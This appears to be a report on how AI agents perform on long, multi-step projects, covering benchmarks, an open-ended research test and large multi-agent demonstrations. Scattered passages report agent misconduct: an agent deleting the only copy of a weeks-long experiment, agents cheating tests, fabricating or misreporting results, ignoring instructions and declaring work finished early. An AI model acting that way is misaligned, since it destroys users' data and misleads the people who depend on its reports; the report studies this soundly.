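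Later, in June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presented even better results from the full benchmark. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, although every model still failed the most complex tasks. Opus 4.7 is two generations older than the best models in Multi-step SWE, so newer models may well score higher.

The high scores may be partly due to larger budgets. Many software benchmarks stop an agent once it has spent between $1 and $10, even on work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode allows far more, and a single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600. This is close to the $3,000 that Replit gave its agents to build DataCat, and much less than a software engineer would charge for several weeks of work.

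Rebuilding a program is also unusually well suited to an agent, because the goal stays the same throughout and the original program defines everything the new one should do. Some companies need this kind of work, for example when they replace an old system with a version in a modern language, but most new products have no original to copy. Models may also have been trained on the source code of well-known programs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own benchmark, which uses public projects too.

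### Why a 27-hour horizon and an 18.5% completion rate can both be true

Many of the projects are longer than 27 hours. SWE-Marathon's designers estimate that each of its tasks would take an expert at least 40 hours. On METR's logistic curve, with its average slope, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour tasks. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, which is slightly older than the best models in SWE-Marathon. A top score below 30% is therefore roughly what METR's results would predict.

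Multi-step SWE measures the length of its projects by the agent's time limit, which has a median of 16 hours. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so many of these projects would probably take a person well over 27 hours.

Requiring success at every step lowers the rate further. Suppose an agent has a 27-hour horizon and each step would take a person about five hours. The agent would pass about 80% of such steps, and if they were independent, it would pass eight in a row only 17% of the time. This is close to 18.5% partly by luck, because the real steps vary in length and their results are far from independent. But the calculation shows that an agent can have both a long horizon and a low completion rate.

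Multi-step SWE also grades more harshly than most customers would. An attempt fails if the agent breaks something in the third step, even if it repairs it in the fourth. In the projects about making software faster, the agent must be faster than the reference solution at every step.

Other differences would remain even if the lengths and the grading matched. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people working on a project learn things they need later. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that a programmer finishes each part with a slightly better understanding of the whole, and that these small insights can eventually lead to a new approach. An agent that loses its memory after each part can't learn this way, which may be one reason agents do so badly when requirements change. Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its attempts to make existing software faster, but only 1.3% of its attempts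 to carry a system through successive versions of a standard, a difference that a single completion rate for "software projects" would hide.

### How feedback helps agents recover

Agents that make mistakes can still succeed if something in their environment exposes the mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, mostly from coding and computer-use benchmarks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and AI judges assessed whether the agent ever noticed it.

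Coding agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a coding agent breaks something, a failing test or an error message often reveals the fault, and a passing test later confirms the repair. The computer-use agents got less feedback, so they seldom fixed the mistakes they noticed.

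The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups did different tasks, which may not have been equally hard. "Computer use" here also means typing commands into a terminal, which provides more feedback than a shop's website or an email to a supplier. If coding agents rely on feedback to recover from mistakes, their success rates will overstate how well the same models would run a project in which mistakes produce no error message.

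Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. A coding agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. These runs averaged only about 30 steps, far fewer than a project lasting days would need. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct, so a person who checked only that step would have missed the failure.

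AI models are not yet good at finding these mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best succeeded less than a third of the time. A much smaller model trained on the annotations did better. Using it to pick the best of several attempts at the same task, without changing the agents, raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a coding benchmark.

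An agent can pass the final test and still do damage along the way. In an audit of all the runs, including successful ones, AI judges identified 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

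## Tests with vague goals and no answer key

An agent rebuilding an existing program can compare its output with the original's until the two match, but one asked to find out why a company is losing customers has nothing to check its answer against. It must decide what would count as an answer, whether a hint in the data is worth another day's work, and when it knows enough to stop.

Bad decisions of this kind rarely produce an error message. An agent can drop a promising idea after a weak test and still do competent work afterward, so it gets little of the feedback that lets coding agents recover from their mistakes.

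### Why automatic rewards help less

Training that rewards correct answers works well for programming and mathematics. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction. Tests can grade a program in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then luck may have played a large part in the outcome.

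Developers can have human experts judge the work instead of using tests, but experts are slow and expensive. An AI judge is cheaper, but an agent trained to satisfy it will learn to produce whatever the judge accepts, including work with faults the judge can't detect.

Benchmarks have a similar bias. Naam argues that because answers must be graded mechanically, benchmark designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. The easiest tasks to train on are therefore also the easiest to measure, so a model's scores can rise quickly while its judgment improves slowly or not at all.

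### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent had to do the research and write its own paper. One of the original paper's authors, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper like any other conference submission. Two members of the team announced the results in August in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

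The first question was whether developers can break an AI model's personality into traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, and full access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and start other agents to help it. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper.

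People intervened in three ways, none of which gave the agents a research idea. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read.

Both agents finished a paper. The first changed a model's weights to alter traits such as cheerfulness and formality, but conceded that this worked no better than an existing method in a fair comparison. The second tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. It proposed a simpler alarm instead. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones.

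| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that it concluded no signal could work after only a few had failed. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried do fail, so the individual results were probably right even though the conclusion did not follow from them.

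The agents' literature reviews did impress both reviewers, and the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented chips. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory.

### Where the research went wrong

Both agents abandoned good ideas too quickly. The personality agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and evaluate three methods. It saw some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours.

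The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so they tended to end up with the least interesting one.

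In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight, responding with caveats and narrower claims. One outside tool was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although each could have given the problem to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

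The agents were also bad at deciding when to stop. One used just over a third of its budget for the model, and the other used about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Both agents ignored explicit instructions, and both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been grounds for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

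The test may have encouraged some of this, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. A person who delegates a real project would often rather hear early that it has failed and get the unspent money back.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case. These agents behaved much better than those in SWE-Marathon, many of which tried to cheat the tests, although here there was no automatic test to cheat.

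### How much the two rejections prove

An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two rejections can't establish that the success rate is low. The very low scores and the similarities between the two agents' failures are more informative.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the team have also publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They disclose this and recruited collaborators with other views. The collaborators disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

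Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw was at fault. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. By the time it settled on an approach, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find and use real data that had changed over time, but Kirgis and colleagues judged that its work made no new contribution. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

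Before the experiments, twelve of the collaborators, who study AI agents professionally, predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Eleven predicted specific problems, and nine of those underestimated the agents' engineering ability. They expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which did not happen.

### METR's judgment tasks

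In one of the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but it also quotes METR's grade for newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both findings and says no design was good enough for METR to use.

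These findings can both be true, though either alone is misleading. Usefulness is the standard that matters to someone delegating a project, and a competent proposal can still not be worth the staff time needed to run it.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September as one of five tasks for evaluating Opus 5.5. Tasks like these test whether a model can recognise good reasoning, which an agent needs to do when it reviews its own work.

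The gap also appears within a single model. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model completed some software tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill on a larger scale. Models had to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

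The human figure is as high as it is partly because the researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and because Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More reasoning seems to help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

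### Research with a measurable result

AI agents do much better at research when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at such work. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model, and an automatic test scored training speed and model quality. METR (2026) later gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a constrained version of the same challenge. The model's strong performance was one of METR's main reasons for judging it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

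Such work still takes some judgment, because an agent has to choose its experiments. Researchers call this skill research taste. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it, uses the term "tactical taste" for designing experiments and interpreting their results. Researchers with good taste pick the right experiments, so they need fewer of them and use less computing power.

But a measurable result makes the task much less open. After each experiment, the model can check a number to see whether its last choice helped. It doesn't have to decide what success means or whether anybody would care about the finished result. *TastyBench* compares choosing a goal to picking a mountain, and here somebody else has already chosen.

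The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed partly because they chose weak experiments and read too much into the results. A newer model may be better at this. Researchers could test this by giving newer models unpublished questions of the same kind. If a model that excelled at measurable research still wrote papers that the original authors firmly rejected, its skill at choosing experiments would not be enough for open-ended research.

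### Freelance projects judged by people

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created the Remote Labor Index to test agents on work that clients have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including animation. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

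An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it meets the same standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, so people can judge this work consistently even though it can't be graded automatically.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave these scores for three newer models:

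| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5, so the best agents can probably do better now.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The newer agents also had improved scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each piece of work until that agent approved it or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

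The failures are often visible only to someone who inspects the work carefully. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On the newer models, it accepted far too much work: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them. But a company that used it to train agents would often reward work that clients would reject, including convincing fakes.

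Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. A model's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular freelance project.

These goals are much less vague than a research question, because a client has already written down what to deliver. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. Someone would still have to find the client and work out what they need.

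### Whether judgment is a lasting gap

Some researchers expect poor judgment to hold agents back for a long time. The main reason is the lack of a good training signal, which more computing power doesn't obviously fix. Kirgis and colleagues also connect the agents' failures to language models' known tendency not to question the premise of a request. They cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they learned, but did not improve.

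If this gap lasts, faster engineering will help less than people might expect. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole can speed up. Suppose judgment takes a fifth of a project's time, and agents do everything else a hundred times faster. The project becomes less than five times faster, and a person still has to do the judging.

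The other view is that AI systems' judgment is about a year behind their engineering and is improving at a similar pace. METR's evaluation designs went from clearly below the required standard to borderline in about a year.

On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete half of the projects by early 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, and part of the rise came from better scaffolds and bigger budgets. Still, such a steep increase would be hard to reconcile with a permanent barrier.

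In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to a METR report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. He concludes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and is improving faster. This is weaker evidence about AI's judgment, because people at the company can still choose the research directions and reject bad work.

The evidence favours a lag for judgments whose results somebody can eventually measure, such as which experiment to run next. Developers can turn these into training tasks, even if each attempt takes longer to grade. The only evidence on judgments about what is worth doing is two rejected papers, a handful of METR tasks and 92 pairs of proposals, which is too little to show a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

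Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their test regularly with new papers and newer models. In summer 2026, agents could do all the engineering that the two research projects required. If agents' judgment is only about a year behind their engineering, then in summer 2027 they should begin to write papers that the original authors would accept.

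## Large projects built by teams of agents

AI companies have published demonstrations far larger than most benchmark tasks. In 2026, teams of 16 to about 10,000 agents wrote a compiler, built a web browser and solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. People prepared each project carefully and chose which results to publish, so it matters exactly what the agents did and what they were given.

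### How a team of agents works

A team usually consists of many copies of one or two AI models. A scaffold gives each copy a role and passes files between the copies. They share no memory, so the team has to write down anything it will need later.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that worked for ten days while a person checked in once a day. The team's goal was to reproduce a published finding that a model collapses if it trains on examples from a version of itself that is too old, but that a particular correction keeps it stable.

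The work starts from a goal file. A second file holds the person's answers to earlier questions, and the coordinating agent reads it every time it wakes so that the agent can keep working while the person is away. The wording of the goal matters a lot because agents may follow it for days. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a browser that agents built at the software company Cursor. An instruction to implement the web's technical specifications led them to work at length on obscure features that pages rarely use.

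A planner turns the goal into tasks. In Nijkamp and colleagues' team of agents, the planner was the coordinating agent, which ran about once an hour. Each time, it read a short summary of the project's status, decided what to do next and saved its conclusions before it stopped. It could read at most forty lines of any log, so that raw output didn't fill its context window.

Each worker receives a single-file brief that sets out the task, its purpose, the files to read, the constraints and what to return. Workers can run in parallel if their tasks don't overlap. Over the ten days, the team used 438 worker sessions, 403 of them at the cheaper of two levels.

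A reviewer then looks for mistakes. For this, Nijkamp and colleagues used a fresh session that had not seen the discussion behind the work. Wroblewski's notes from an industry event, *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026), report that such reviewers regularly spot options the original agent never considered. In the ten-day project, 30 reviews produced seven critical findings. One reviewer noticed that a model could satisfy the automatic checker without solving the planned tasks, and the team rebuilt the tasks before using them. However, a fresh context doesn't remove blind spots that come from the model itself.

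Tests show the workers whether they are getting closer to the goal. For each experiment, the team wrote down in advance what would count as success, how much computing power the experiment could use, and when to stop it early. A rule like this might have helped the research agents that abandoned good ideas after one weak result.

The team also needs rules for handling failure. If work fails a review, the worker gets the comments and tries again. After a second failure, the task moves to a stronger model, and eventually to the person. If the coordinating agent crashes, it restarts from its last saved notes. After repeated crashes, a monitoring program halts it instead.

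Nijkamp and colleagues derive this design from seven bottlenecks. All of them arise because the project is too long for one context window, one running program or one person's attention.

| Bottleneck | Why it arises | What the team does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent must act more often than the person looks in | A clock wakes the agent, which reads the goal and the person's past decisions |
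| Horizon | No context window can hold the whole project | Each level of the team reads a short summary of the level below |
| State | Every running program eventually ends | Agents keep everything they need in files |
| Resilience | Some component will fail along the way | The level above detects the failure and restarts the work |
| Delegation | The work is too much for one process | Briefs go down, and results and questions come back up |
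| Correctness | Nobody checks each step, and summaries hide the evidence | Agents fix the criteria in advance, and independent reviewers check the work |
| Cost | The best model is too expensive to use for everything | A cheaper model tries first |

The coordinating agent lost its context 47 times and resumed from its files each time. The team reproduced the finding and used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours of chip time it was allowed. It also sent 25 questions or problems to the person, and its records list nine decisions that only the person could make. The person was therefore an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, with much more influence than someone who could only stop the project. The agents also knew which result they were supposed to get. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof.

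### Dividing the work

Cursor tried three other designs before it found one that could organise hundreds of agents. In the first, all agents were equal. They claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock prevented two agents from editing it at once. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

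The second design had a planner, a lead agent that carried out the plan, workers, and a judge that decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the problems, but the team had to wait for its slowest worker and could not adapt its initial plan to what the workers discovered. Lin then gave planning and execution to a single agent. That agent had too much to do, and began refusing to plan, doing the workers' jobs itself, and declaring the project finished too early.

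In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. It then sends back a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the plan, so an agent that can change the plan learns of failures.

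Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The team then tolerated small errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them. According to Lin, the error rate stayed low and steady, but a version for release would still need a final round of repairs.

### Three ways of learning from failure

The simplest way for an agent to learn from a failure is to read the error message or the reviewer's comments and try something else within the same run. The lesson is lost when the run ends, so the next agent can make the same mistake.

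Agents can also leave notes for later sessions. In the ten-day project, a worker that was supposed to watch a running job stopped too early and left an expensive machine idle. A rule against this was added to every later brief. When it happened again, the rule was built into the scaffold, which now prevents such workers from stopping early, and the problem did not recur. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general kind of note called a skill, a reusable procedure with its own checks and recovery steps.

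Notes don't require access to the model's weights, so any customer can use them. But they can preserve errors as well as lessons. If an agent tests a good idea with a weak experiment and records that the idea doesn't work, later agents may never try it again.

The third way is to retrain the model on records of past attempts. The lesson can then carry over to other projects without anyone having to find and read a note. Retraining needs many examples, a reliable way to score them and access to the model's weights, which only the developer has for the leading models. Nijkamp and colleagues did no retraining, but they point out that the records of attempts and reviews from their team of agents could serve as training data.

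When a demonstration improves from one run to the next, it is easy to mistake what people learned for what the agents learned. Lin rewrote the browser team's instructions between runs after seeing what had gone wrong. For example, after agents in one run borrowed code they were supposed to write, a later run used an explicit list of forbidden software libraries.

### Cursor's web browser

Cursor had agents build a web browser to test its scaffold, and never intended anyone to use the browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reported that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine, according to an interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

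Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Others at first couldn't get it to work at all. A pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes, checked the last 100 versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Cursor's tolerance of small errors may partly explain this, but the company also hadn't published a version known to work.

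A few days later, Cursor added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) followed them and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button. The browser couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because the agents had switched off that unfinished feature.

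The cost is unclear. Lin reported trillions of tokens. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such demonstrations, lists about 3 billion tokens and a cost of $10,000 to $50,000. The survey's token count is probably too low. During Willison's interview, the display for one machine in a later run appeared to show more than 13 billion tokens after 46 hours. At the survey's implied price, each trillion tokens would cost at least $3.3 million, although discounts for text that a model has already processed could make the actual cost much lower.

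During a run, people had almost exactly as much control as someone who sets a goal and can then only stop the work. Lin told Willison that nobody could steer the system once it had its instructions, and that "the only thing you can do is stop it". But the project involved several runs, and people redesigned the scaffold and rewrote the goal between runs. Lin blames the original specification for the first simple version's architecture, which could never have become a full browser.

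The critic embedding-shapes then built another browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that the result could also display web pages. The critic directed the agent throughout, and the two browsers have different features. Still, a million lines of code is a poor measure of how much useful work the larger team did.

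### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C. The goal was to compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

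Carlini's agents had no planner. Each agent picked what looked like the next most obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small text file. Cursor's equal-status agents had failed with a similar system, but they all had to edit the same file, while Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task. Carlini's agents also had a large set of tests that failed for unrelated reasons. Each agent could work on a different failing test, which removed much of the need for a planner.

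This stopped working when the agents began compiling Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Without Carlini's test, 15 of the 16 agents would have continued to add very little.

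The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, although for one of them it relied on GCC for a small part of the job. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites and could compile the video game Doom. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

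The compiler shows why multiplying error rates can mislead. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) calculates that if each of the compiler's 351 files had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 2.9%. The tests kept exposing faults that the agents could fix, so the agents didn't need to get every file right at the first attempt.

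The compiler still had faults that the tests didn't cover. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, cites an early check in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. The mistranslated programs ran but could give wrong answers. Regehr then had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fix the bugs as they turned up. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more programs from each tool revealed no further errors of this kind. The original team might have found these bugs too if someone had given it the same tools.

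Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The project's description, *Claude's C Compiler*, says that a person wrote test cases but did not help Claude debug the program or comment on the quality of its code. It also advises against using the compiler.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 8 September that OpenAI's agents had proved that this can happen, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force that moves it is smooth.

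OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model needed 17 more hours to translate the proof and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

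In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the cost at several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives also put it in the "millions of dollars". Public prices give a similar figure. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million.

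People steered this run while it was under way. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier problem. Partway through, they replaced the model with a newer version, though OpenAI does not report training the newer version on the agents' failed attempts. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed these on to other groups, including the one that found the proof. The mathematical ideas they passed on came from the agents, but people decided where to direct the effort. The agents in the earlier test of open-ended research were bad at this kind of decision.

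Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge did using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

Searching for a proof suits a huge team better than building a browser does. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they don't, so many were bound to fail. Those failures cost money but could not damage the successful proof. In a browser, every part has to work with the others, so one agent's mistake can break another's work.

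### What the agents started with

| | Browser | Compiler | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | Cursor's engineer | Anthropic's researcher | OpenAI's staff |
| What checked the work | Web standards, reference images and a compiler | Existing tests, new tests by Carlini, and GCC | Lean |
| What the agents could copy | Existing browsers and libraries | The design of existing compilers | A promising method, but no finished proof |
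| Failed attempts | Failed designs described, number of runs unpublished | Older models' results described, number of runs unpublished | Work on other Millennium problems, with no solutions announced |
| Upkeep | First version unsuitable for extension | New features often broke old ones | None, but people must be able to understand it |

People chose all three goals, and others had already defined each one in great detail. Published standards describe how a browser should display a page. The Clay Institute's official description specifies what would settle the Navier–Stokes problem, and Lean can check each step of a proof. According to Quanta Magazine, people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Most companies that want a new product have nothing this precise to give their agents.

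The teams also had varying amounts of earlier work to draw on. Lattner (2026), an experienced compiler engineer, concludes in the review *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude's training data included two established compilers, GCC and LLVM. Lattner compares Claude's compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build and finds nothing new in it. Some of its design also seemed to aim at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. The agents building the browser used existing libraries for jobs such as page layout, though they were supposed to build it from scratch.

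The Navier–Stokes proof is the strongest evidence that agents can go beyond existing work, because nobody had a finished proof to copy. But the agents started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for building a solution with infinite speeds out of an endless series of well-behaved ones. Their version needed a force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

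Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed. Carlini reports that the Opus 4 models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini does not say whether Opus 4.6 succeeded on its first full attempt. OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the lack of announced solutions to those problems is little evidence of whether the agents could have solved them.

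The compiler gives the best evidence on upkeep, and it is mixed. Carlini tried hard to remove its remaining limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke working code. Kapoor and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling at around 100,000 lines of code. Regehr, however, found that Codex could repair specific bugs when given only a short failing example and two good compilers for comparison. Regehr didn't try to understand the code and doesn't know whether the repairs are good. Agents may therefore be able to keep such a program running for some time, but if they get stuck, no human engineer will know how it works.

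A finished proof can't stop working the way software can, but mathematicians have to understand it before they can build on it. A proof that passes a computer check can still be hard to read. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof from the separate work with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### What a demonstration can show

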